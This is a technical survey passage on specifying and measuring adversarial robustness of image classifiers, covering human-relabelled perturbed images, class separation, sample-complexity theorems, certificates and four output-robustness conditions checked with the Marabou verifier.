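One network came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, it would give the correct original label at every point within an L∞ radius of 0.4. On the automated images at that radius, the network agreed with the human labels 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 63% according to its detailed results. On the hand-made images, it agreed only 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

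The proof correctly established that the corrupted-instance risk on the test set was at most 13%. But the hand-altered digits came from randomly chosen test images, and for 88% of those images, the ball contained a point that the network and people labeled differently. The error-region risk on this small sample was therefore at least 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared several networks on the automatically generated images whose meaning had changed. At radius 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. The altered digits lay outside those smaller radii, so these networks did not violate their specification, but they had become insensitive to changes larger than it covered.

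A simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical example shows how a classifier can ignore changes of meaning and still score well on a test set. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and it nearly always has the same sign as the first in the collected data, but has little to do with the label elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on the data, and no L∞ perturbation smaller than 1 can change its prediction, so its robust accuracy at radius 0.99 is nearly perfect. But changing the first number by just over 0.5 can flip the true label of any input, so the error-region risk is 1. MNIST has such features. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in the dataset, even under L∞ noise of 0.4.

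The 88% may not be typical, because 0.4 is a large radius, close to the 0.5 at which every digit can be turned grey, and the figure drops to 26% at radius 0.3. But 0.3 is the customary radius for MNIST, and changing the meaning of a quarter of the digits is still a significant effect. Others have argued that the customary radii are small enough to be safe because examples of different classes lie far apart in the standard datasets, a property called r-separation. That argument doesn't cover the hand-altered digits, because they were not in a dataset.

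### Human labels at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report that their best network correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images. The three people then labelled the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions.

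Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class. In the rest, no object was clearly visible.

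Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. People therefore could not get a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only the original labels as correct. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.49%.

The exact figure is uncertain because the study used only three labellers, all from the team that ran it. The attacks also targeted only one network, and the share of invalid images probably depends on the network, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work finding that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. The study examined only images on which the network failed, so it could not find invariance adversarial examples. The true label may therefore change within the ball for more than 7% of the test images.

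Later observations support the same conclusion but are less systematic. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that an attack within 8/255 had altered, along with a short list of possible classes. The audience mostly chose the attack's labels, "road" for a house and "mountain" for a picture of the sea. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found no consistent L2 distance at which altered CIFAR-10 images become ambiguous to a person. An altered ship at distance 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while an altered horse at distance 1.2 was still clearly a horse. This was their own impression of a few pictures, but it is what one would expect if distance is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed.

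On CIFAR-10, perturbations of up to 8/255 usually leave an image's correct label unchanged, but they change it often enough to matter for a network with robust accuracy above 70%. If two strong networks differ by a few points, an engineer should have people relabel the attacked images before deciding which is better.

Robustness within a ball also doesn't ensure that a network categorizes images the way people do. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories. On pictures designed to divide other pairs of classifiers, each of the four robust classifiers predicted the human answers better than chance, but less well than the majority judgement of other participants did. The same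 was true of 17 other robust models. These results count against using a robust network as a substitute for human labellers. They don't refute any local robustness claim, because the pictures were not small perturbations of benign inputs.

### Cutting the ball where another example begins

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, propose keeping the ball around each example but removing the parts that are closer to other examples. Suppose that, with full balls, the point (1, 1) has class A, the point (2, 1) has class B, and the L2 radius is 1. Each ball then contains the other point, so no classifier can be right on both points and robust on either. Raising robust accuracy therefore requires misclassifying one of the points.

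Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary to the Voronoi cell of x, the set of all points that are closer to x than to any other example in the dataset. The perturbation set becomes

R(x) = B(x, ε) ∩ Vor(x).

In the example, the cells of the two points meet halfway between them, on the line x1 = 1.5, and the perturbation sets no longer overlap. If ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two examples, the cells don't cut off any part of the perturbation sets, and the measure equals ordinary robust accuracy. For larger ε, a network can still be both accurate and robust on the dataset.

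As ε grows without limit, the sets together fill the whole input space apart from the borders between cells. Kim and colleagues prove that, ignoring those borders, the only classifier that then gets a perfect score on the training data is the one that gives every input the label of its nearest training example. This is a weakness of the repair, because nearest neighbours in pixel distance are a poor guide to what a picture shows, yet at large radii classifiers score better by agreeing with them. Kim and colleagues leave aside how well such a classifier would do on new data.

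The cut also does not remove every invariance adversarial example. A 3 redrawn as a 5 can still be closer to the original 3 than to any other image in the dataset, and it then stays in the perturbation set with the wrong label. The set depends on the data too, since adding an example shrinks the cells around it, so a specification that uses this adversary has to name the exact dataset as well as ε.

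### Perturbation sets that are not balls

The rotations of up to 5 degrees in ISO/IEC's car example form the perturbation set

{ x rotated by θ : −5° ≤ θ ≤ 5° }.

A rotation has a single free parameter, the angle, so a tester can check a 10-degree range in steps of a tenth of a degree with 101 images. This does not prove that the prediction stays the same at the angles in between. The specification must also define how the software computes pixel values after the rotation and what fills the empty corners, because these details change the perturbed image x'.

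A set of allowed perturbations can combine transformations with a norm ball. In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues used an adversary that slightly rotated and shifted a digit, then added L∞ noise. On digits whose meaning had changed, networks trained against this adversary agreed with people more often than networks trained against noise alone. With large noise radii, they still did worse than an undefended network.

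A patch adversary can change anything inside one small square but nothing outside it, like someone putting a sticker on a road sign. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions and 75 free colour values at each. An L∞ radius describes this set badly, because the values inside the patch can change by as much as 1. The main threat to the true label is that the patch may cover or redraw the part of the image that determines it. An attack by Tramèr and colleagues that limited only the number of changed pixels gives some idea of this risk. It led people to switch labels on 55% of MNIST digits, with about 26 changed pixels per successful image, though it could choose pixels that a square patch would not cover.

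Shirian and colleagues list other alternatives from the literature, including distances learned from data to imitate human perception, and transport costs, which measure how much pixel brightness has to move and how far. A learned distance can match human judgement better than a norm, but it makes the property depend on a second model, so the specification must state that model's exact version. Requiring robustness to several perturbation sets at once is equivalent to requiring robustness to their union.

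Researchers can test a perturbation set of any shape by asking people to classify the perturbed inputs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for an attack that overlays geometric masks on photographs. Six people sorted the masked pictures into ten classes with no time limit, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level. The test used one mask configuration, chosen because it was among the most effective against some of the networks, and the classes were visually distinct. A set that passes this test would need a new check before anyone used it to test a network that must distinguish similar dog breeds.

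## Checking what is assumed about the input distribution

Even at a well-chosen radius, robust accuracy depends on which inputs the perturbation balls are centred on. The usual definitions assume that the benign input x comes from the data distribution D, that the test set represents D, that the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, and that nobody has already altered x. Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

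### The test set as a stand-in for D

Suppose a network is correct and robust on 7,000 of 10,000 images drawn independently from D. The standard error of its robust accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so the sampling uncertainty is about one point either way. Rare inputs are a bigger problem. A kind of input that makes up one in 10,000 draws from D has a 37% chance of being absent from a test set of this size. The network can also fail on every image in a class that makes up 1% of the test set and lose only one point of total accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) therefore suggests the stricter goal of retaining accuracy on each class separately.

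These calculations assume that the test set is a random sample from D, which is often doubtful. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that standard image datasets carry geographic and cultural biases from the way people collected them, which limits how far results transfer. The test set alone can't reveal such a mismatch, so someone has to collect and label a fresh sample where the system will operate.

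An adversary can also break the first assumption outright, by choosing which x to perturb.

### How far apart the classes are

If a cat image and a dog image lie less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. No classifier can then give the right label throughout both balls. A distribution avoids this problem if it has r-separation, which Yang and colleagues define as follows:

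d(x, z) ≥ 2r for all inputs x and z of different classes.

The condition covers only inputs that D can produce, not every point in the input space.

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets, using the L∞ norm. For each training and test image, they searched the training set exhaustively for the nearest image of another class. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups selected ImageNet categories into nine classes.

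| Dataset | Radius ε | Required distance 2ε | Minimum train-train distance | Minimum test-train distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every minimum exceeds 2ε. For the CIFAR-10 training set, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255 ≈ 0.031. The MNIST result depends more on the choice of radius, since its ε of 0.1 is well below the customary 0.3. The training digits are still far enough apart at 0.3, but not at 0.4, where the required distance of 0.8 exceeds the minimum of 0.737.

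The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 training images. One photograph appears twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, so the true minimum distance between classes is zero and no classifier can be right on both copies. Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and Yang and colleagues also excluded two very noisy images. A few conflicts like these barely affect the best achievable robust accuracy, but they reduce the minimum distance to zero. Testers who measure separation should therefore report both the minimum distance and the number of pairs that violate separation.

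### Why separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist

Let g be the classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the closest member. Take any x of class y, and any x' within a distance ε < r of x. Class y has a member within ε of x', namely x itself. For any member z of another class, the triangle inequality gives

d(x', z) ≥ d(x, z) − d(x, x') ≥ 2r − ε > ε.

So class y is closest to x', and g labels x' correctly. This holds for every x, so g has 100% robust accuracy at every radius below r. At exactly r, a point halfway between two classes can produce a tie.

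Yang and colleagues state the theorem in terms of scores, which are the distances to each class divided by r. Moving the input by a distance t changes each score by at most t/r, so the scores can't change abruptly near a data point. Other researchers had argued that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, based partly on a synthetic distribution whose classes overlap. Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes don't overlap like this, so the conflict must come from current training methods.

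The theorem is sound, but the measurements support it less strongly than they seem to. The theorem concerns every input D can produce, and a finite sample can only overestimate the smallest distance between classes. When Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random and measured again, the minimum train-train distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.212 to 0.125, still twice the required 0.062. The theorem would guarantee a perfectly robust classifier for those training images even with meaningless labels. At this radius, separation mainly reflects how thinly 50,000 images are spread over a space of 3,072 dimensions. Separation also doesn't rule out perturbations that change the label.

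The classifier g isn't practical either, because it needs every possible member of each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to its nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.475 with random ones. So the nearest image of the right class is typically hardly closer than the nearest image of a wrong one, and distance gives the rule little information about the correct class.

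To show that neural networks can represent robust classifiers, Yang and colleagues trained some on data that included the test images. On CIFAR-10, one of these networks reached 100.00% accuracy without an attack and 99.99% under attack. Their best network trained without the test images reached 52.32% under attack. An ordinary adversarially trained network had the capacity to be robust, since it scored about 93% under attack on its training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to the test images, where it scored 44%.

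### How much data robustness needs

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) show how large this gap can be. In their construction, each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The label, also 1 or −1, is an arbitrary function φ of these coordinates. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

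Learning an accurate classifier is trivial, because the sign of the last coordinate is always the label. A classifier that rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to 1 or −1 and applies φ to the result is also robust to every perturbation smaller than 1. But a learner has to find φ from examples. An adversary can set the last coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size δ, and the learner then has to guess the label of any combination of coin flips that was not in the training data.

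With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, 23 coordinates are enough to make every learning algorithm fail under attack on average. The examples cover at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations of the first 22 coordinates. Prach and Lampert prove that with n examples and d coordinates, the error under attack, averaged over all functions φ, is at least 1/2 − n/2^d, which is 49.4% here.

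They also prove that exponentially many examples are enough. Suppose inputs have d coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and some classifier is robust at an L∞ radius of δ. A nearest-neighbour rule then reaches an average robust accuracy of 99% at radius δ/2, given 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples. For CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.106 and d = 3,072, that is 37 × 10^3072 examples, so the guarantee has no practical value for images.

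CIFAR-10 shares some features of the construction in a milder form. Prach and Lampert used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512 components, only about 2% of the variation was left, but an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The remaining components carry useful information that an adversary can erase with a small perturbation. Using only the first 16 components, which held about 72% of the variation, a network with built-in guarantees achieved 97% certified robust accuracy on its training images, but an ordinary network reached only about 43% accuracy on test images.

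Prach and Lampert trained networks on different-sized subsets of CIFAR-10. Each doubling of the training data raised certified robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. More computing time on the same data helped much less.

Wider separation between classes can reduce the amount of data needed. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies tasks that some linear classifier solves with perfect accuracy and robustness at radius r. For some of these tasks, the ordinary error after n examples is of order 1/n, but the corrupted-instance risk of any learning algorithm is at least of order d/n, where d is the number of dimensions. The learner has to locate the boundary precisely, and only examples close to it help. If the classes leave an extra margin γ beyond r, some algorithm achieves a risk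 of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the input space. This bound does not depend on d, so an engineer who can choose a radius well below the class separation may need far less data.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) seems to contradict all this. It proves that for any perturbation set, robust learning needs no more data in the worst case than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The result concerns corrupted-instance risk and a fixed class of candidate classifiers. The class's flexibility is measured by its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way.

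Hanneke and Shaeiri's algorithm trains many classifiers, each on a random half of the data, and takes a majority vote. If some member of the class has zero corrupted-instance risk, any classifier trained on an example is correct on every allowed perturbation of it, so only classifiers trained without that example can make errors on it. By counting the possible patterns of errors, they show that if one leaves out each of m examples in turn, the vote fails on at most 60v of them. The expected risk is therefore at most 60v/m, which is 1% for v = 10 and m = 60,000.

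The new theorem does not contradict the two negative results, because it compares worst cases. Prach and Lampert's construction needs a class that contains every possible φ, so with 23 coordinates its VC dimension is about 4.2 million. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, which gives a risk of order d/n, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. Ordinary learning is equally slow in its own worst case but much faster on their well-separated tasks. The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples but not a practical way to train a robust network, since the exact version of the voting algorithm trains on all 2^m subsets of the data.

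### Learning when D could be anything

Gourdeau and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for error-region risk. Their argument builds on the earlier example of bit strings whose first two bits are always equal under D. The function c1 returns the first bit and c2 returns the second. Both are dictators, meaning functions that return one fixed bit of their input. A coin toss decides which of them is the true function, and the learner receives labelled examples.

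The examples look the same in both cases. But flipping one of the first two bits produces a string on which c1 and c2 disagree, and whatever label the learner's classifier h gives that string, it is wrong for one of them. So for every x, an adversary with one flip can make h wrong if the truth is c1 or if it is c2, which gives

risk of h against c1 + risk of h against c2 ≥ 1.

At least one of the two risks is 1/2 or more. Ordinary learning is easy here, because both functions are perfectly accurate on D.

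Gourdeau and colleagues prove more generally that a learner whose number of examples grows polynomially can achieve low error-region risk under every distribution only if the class of possible true functions is trivial. A trivial class has at most two functions. If there are two, they differ on every input, so a single example is enough to identify the true one.

Other classes fail because each contains two functions that agree on some strings and disagree on others. Any bit string can be turned into any other by flipping one bit at a time, so some string z on which the functions agree is one flip away from a string z' on which they disagree. If D puts nearly all its probability on z, a sample will almost certainly contain nothing that distinguishes the functions, but the adversary can change z to z' with one flip.

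This is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, which uses a different risk and only guarantees doing about as well as the best function in the class. Every dictator has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at one flip, because flipping its bit changes its output, so any function would meet that guarantee.

The impossibility arises because the learner has no information about labels off the data. If the allowed perturbations never change the true label, x' has the same label as x, and the dictator example doesn't arise. Gourdeau and colleagues describe other ways to avoid the impossibility. The monotone conjunctions from the earlier examples become learnable if neighbouring strings have similar probabilities under D and the adversary can flip only on the order of log n of the n bits. A learner that can also ask for the labels of inputs it chooses can identify the conjunction exactly, though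 in practice this means paying people to label perturbed inputs.

### When small errors are close to almost everything

Even with unlimited data, the input distribution D can limit robustness. Diochnos and colleagues studied equally likely n-bit strings and asked how many bits an adversary must flip to reach a classifier's error region. They prove that, for any classification task and any classifier with 1% error, an adversary can raise the error to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits.

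The error-region risk at r flips is the share of strings within r flips of the error region, so it depends on how much that region grows when nearby strings are added. A classical theorem shows that balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones, grow the slowest among sets of a given size. Any other error region of the same size is therefore at least as easy for an adversary to reach.

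For n = 10,000, a random string has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2 = 50. The number of ones approximately follows a bell curve, so about 1% of strings have at most 4,883 ones. Suppose these form the error region. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, and an adversary can bring any of them into the error region by changing at most 117 ones to zeros. In general,

flips needed ≈ √n × (Φ⁻¹(0.5) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) / 2 ≈ 1.17√n,

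where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the probability below it. Twice as many flips raise the error to 99%. As a share of the input, the perturbation shrinks as n grows, from 1.2% of the bits at n = 10,000 to 0.37% at n = 100,000.

This argument needs an error region to start from, so it doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. A bound by Shafahi and colleagues does, according to Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Consider inputs in the unit cube, and a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume. The share of the class's inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or for which some point within L2 distance ε has a different prediction, is at least

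1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest probability density of the class. For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U = 2, and the share at ε = 1 is at least 98.6%. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart, so a distance of 1 is small.

Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that results of this kind don't cover the distributions that generate images or voices. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is weak when U, the maximum of the class's density, is large. If a class occupies only 10^−141 of the cube's volume, U is at least 10^141, and the bound is vacuous for distances below about 10.

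Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that every robust classifier depends on this kind of concentration. If a classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at most δ at L2 radius ε, at least one class must have 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most C · e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because only points inside a class's region and at least ε from its boundary are safe, and in many dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies near its boundary. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 10% leaves 0.9^3072 of its volume, or about 10^−141.

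Concentration alone isn't enough, since two classes could be concentrated on the same small set. Pal and colleagues add a condition that resembles r-separation but allows exceptions. Each class k has a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under this condition, there is a classifier with a risk of at most δ + γ.

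One example places one class on a small cap of a sphere and spreads the other evenly over the rest. The first class is concentrated towards the cap's centre, so that its points' distances from the centre are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. An adversary who can move points by 0.01 can therefore push only a tenth of this class out of the cap. When the sphere has many dimensions, nearly all of the second class is far from the cap.

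Pal and colleagues argue that natural images must be concentrated, because people classify them accurately and robustly. This is plausible, but their theorem only shows that a robust classifier exists and gives no general method for finding one.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but not the content. As resolution rose, the volume occupied by each class shrank exponentially, contrary to what most of the inevitability theorems assume. Yet attacks needed less distortion to reach the same success rate, on both standard and robustness-enhanced networks. Concentrated data therefore doesn't make the networks people actually train robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether attacks became easier because of the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

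### Confident predictions far from the data

One possible explanation is that networks assign their labels far too generously. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, from March 2026, reports measurements of the set of all images to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, the researchers started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to raise the class's probability until it passed the threshold. They then estimated the number of dimensions over which the samples spread, using the participation ratio

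(λ1 + λ2 + … )² / (λ1² + λ2² + … ),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network and about 20 for real images. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower dimension, but even the most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only for a few classes in the most robust networks, such as a deer from a set with a ratio of 80.

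The researchers conclude that the excess dimensions cause adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly the whole space is close to every image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension grows. But the correlation across networks is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because the measured dimension partly reflects how easy a network is to fool. When a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a short step from the initial noise, so the samples are still nearly noise and vary in nearly every direction.

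The finding is still useful for checking whether an input comes from D, because a system that accepts only inputs classified with at least 90% confidence will accept a vast number of images that look like noise to people.

### When the received input has already been attacked

In testing, x is a benign image from a dataset, but a deployed system receives an input z and can't determine whether it is benign or an altered version of some unseen x. Many systems could compute a certificate for z, which proves that the prediction stays the same within a stated radius. Cullen and colleagues point out that attacked inputs can have certificates too, so a certificate doesn't show that z is benign or that its label is right. For example, a constant classifier has a certificate for every input. Attacked inputs may tend to have certificates with smaller radii because they lie near decision boundaries,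 but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing.

A weaker conclusion does follow, because distance is symmetric. Suppose the adversary moved x by at most ε to produce z, and the classifier f is locally robust at z with radius ε. Then

‖x − z‖ = ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, so x lies in B(z, ε), and therefore f(x) = f(z).

The system has given the same answer it would have given for the unseen benign input, though that answer may be wrong.

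A successful attack of size at most ε always produces an input that is not robust at ε. For example, suppose a one-dimensional classifier predicts A below zero and B otherwise. If an adversary moves an input from −0.1 to 0.4, the prediction changes from A to B, and the new input has a certificate of almost 0.4. The adversary moved the input by 0.5, so this certificate is too small to rule out an attack of that size. A certificate on a received input is therefore informative only when compared with a justified limit on how far the adversary can move an input.

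Suppose a system answers only when the input it receives has a certificate at radius ε, and the adversary perturbs the original input x by at most ε. Any answer it gives then equals f(x), so it is wrong (judged by the label of x) only when f is wrong on x. If x is drawn from D and f has 5% error on unperturbed inputs from D, the system answers wrongly on at most 5% of all requests. This bound no longer holds if the adversary chooses x, because they can start from an input that f misclassifies.

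Such a system will also refuse some requests, and an adversary can cause refusals deliberately. If the classifier is robust at radius ε around x, any perturbed input z within ε of x gets the same label as x. But z may not itself be robust at ε, because the ball of radius ε around z can extend as far as 2ε from x. For every allowed z to be robust at ε, the classifier must be robust at 2ε around x. For the usual CIFAR-10 radius, that means 16/255 instead of 8/255.

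The symmetry also fails for some perturbation sets that are not balls. If an adversary can add up to ten keywords to a PDF but can't remove any, the original of a received file could be any version with up to ten keywords deleted. A proof that the label survives further additions doesn't apply to those versions, so a check on received files has to cover deletions instead.

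## Stating how strong the requirement is and which inputs it covers

Besides the comparison, the perturbation set and the source of benign inputs, a specification has to define what must stay the same at x', since a network produces scores as well as a label. It also has to define how many inputs the requirement covers.

### Four output conditions

Local robustness ignores the scores. Casadio and colleagues compare four output conditions that different training methods aim for, often without stating them. Write F(x) for the vector of scores, y for the true label c(x) of the original input, and F_y for the score of that label. Each condition must hold for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε:

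classification robustness: F_y(x') is the highest score at x'

strong classification robustness: F_y(x') > η

standard robustness: ‖F(x') − F(x)‖ ≤ δ

Lipschitz robustness: ‖F(x') − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x' − x‖

Classification robustness uses the corrupted-instance comparison, so the share of test inputs that satisfy it is the robust accuracy. Strong classification robustness requires the true class's score to reach a fixed threshold η, rather than to be the highest, so that training can use the requirement as a penalty. Standard and Lipschitz robustness leave out the true label and compare the network's outputs at the perturbed input with its outputs at x, so they also apply to a network that outputs a steering angle and has no labels.

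*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) adds a version of classification robustness that doesn't use the true label. This is ordinary local robustness, which requires the same class, right or wrong, to have the highest score throughout the ball.

### Which condition implies which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL. Inside the ball, ‖x' − x‖ is at most ε, so

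‖F(x') − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x' − x‖ ≤ εL.

The converse fails, because standard robustness limits how much the score changes but not how fast. Suppose a network with one input has a score that is 0 at x, rises linearly to δ over a distance of δ/(2L), and then stays there. The score never changes by more than δ, but its slope during the rise is 2L. So for any L, some network meets the standard condition but violates the Lipschitz one.

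Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5. When the true class has a probability above 0.5, the other probabilities sum to less than 0.5, so none can exceed it. With η = 0.4, probabilities of 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for another would pass the threshold and still give the wrong label. Setting η to exactly 0.5 would also work, since the inequality is strict, but it leaves no room for rounding. The converse fails here too, because the most likely of ten classes can have a probability of only 0.3.

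Conditions on labels and conditions on distances don't imply each other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a digit that a network labels 7 with a probability of only 51%. A perturbation that lowers this probability to 49% can change the label to 9 although the scores barely move. One that raises it to 91% moves the scores much further but leaves the label the same. Casadio and colleagues regard the jump to 91% as the real fault and the switch to 9 as a false alarm. For a machine that acts only on the label, though, the switch is the fault, because the jump doesn't affect what the machine does.

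A limit on how far the scores can move also guarantees that the label stays the same at inputs where the top score leads by enough. If no score can move by more than δ, the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most 2δ, so an input with a gap larger than 2δ keeps its label.

An engineer whose tool checks only classification robustness or only standard robustness may still be able to check the other. Wurm proves that for ReLU networks and L∞ distance, one can quickly turn any question about either property into a question about the other for a modified network. For example, the modified network can output the sum of the amounts by which other classes' scores exceed F_y. This sum is zero wherever no other class beats y, so classification robustness (with ties allowed) holds if the sum is zero at x and doesn't change within the ball. The second of these conditions is standard robustness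 with δ = 0.

### Training for one condition and checking another

Casadio and colleagues tested these relations on networks with one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs, using Fashion-MNIST and ten classes from GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. For each dataset, they trained one network normally and three with a penalty for violating one of the conditions. They then ran Marabou, a program that tries to prove or refute such conditions, on 200 test images at an L∞ radius of 0.1, with δ = 10 and L = 10. None of the eight networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness at any image. The table gives the percentage of images at which the other two conditions held, first for Fashion-MNIST and then for GTSRB.

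| Condition checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

Casadio and colleagues found that training for Lipschitz robustness gave more standard robustness than training for standard robustness itself, and they conclude that engineers should train for a stronger condition than the one they want to prove. Their choice of numbers weakens this conclusion, because with L = 10 and ε = 0.1 the Lipschitz condition limits the change in the scores to 1, while the standard condition allows a change of δ = 10. Some of the gain may come from this tighter limit, so training for standard robustness with δ = 1 would have been a fairer comparison.

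The Fashion-MNIST network met the standard condition on every image but kept the correct label throughout the ball on only 34% of them. Scores could range from −100 to 100, and a δ of 10 lets each score change by up to 10, so the gap between two scores can shrink by up to 20. A supplier could therefore truthfully report 100% standard robustness for a network whose labels an adversary can often change.

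Training for strong classification robustness barely helped, since the gain from 1.5% to 2.0% is a single image. These networks clip scores to the allowed range because Marabou could not handle the usual final step that turns scores into probabilities. The proof that strong classification robustness implies classification robustness assumes probabilities, so it doesn't apply to these networks.

The complete failure on Lipschitz robustness is harder to interpret. Casadio and colleagues also conclude that verifiers such as Marabou cannot yet feasibly check this condition, so the failure may be partly due to the verifier.

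Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) met this limitation in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. Their network steers a small drone, modelled on a gliding seed, by shifting its centre of mass. They trained it for Lipschitz robustness, but their Marabou set-up could not include the distance between the two inputs in the formula, so they checked standard robustness with δ = L/ε. For ε = 0.001 and L = 0.00001, this gives δ = 0.01. The condition held at 17.0% of the training points for an ordinary network and 23.9% for the one trained for Lipschitz robustness. Lipschitz robustness with the same L would have allowed an output change of at most εL, which is a million times smaller than δ. Passing the check therefore shows that the output changes by at most 0.01, but gives little evidence that the Lipschitz condition holds.

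Classification robustness is the natural requirement for a classifier whose label triggers an action. It is also the easiest to explain, because its only parameter is ε. Standard robustness suits controllers and other systems in which the size of the output matters, provided someone can justify δ in the output's units. Lipschitz robustness adds protection against sudden jumps, but L is hard to choose. Casadio and colleagues point out that nobody knows what it means for two probability distributions to differ by at most twice the distance between two images.

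### Satisfaction, security and accuracy

Casadio and colleagues propose three measures for any of the four conditions:

- Satisfaction is the share of inputs at which the condition holds throughout the ball.
- Security is the share of inputs at which a particular attack finds no violation. They used a gradient attack.
- Accuracy is the share of randomly drawn points in the ball that meet the condition, averaged over inputs.

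If a condition holds throughout a ball, neither an attack nor a random draw can find a violation there. Satisfaction is therefore never higher than security or accuracy, apart from sampling error when they are measured on different sets of inputs. Either security or accuracy can be the higher of the two, since an attack can miss a violation that a random draw hits.

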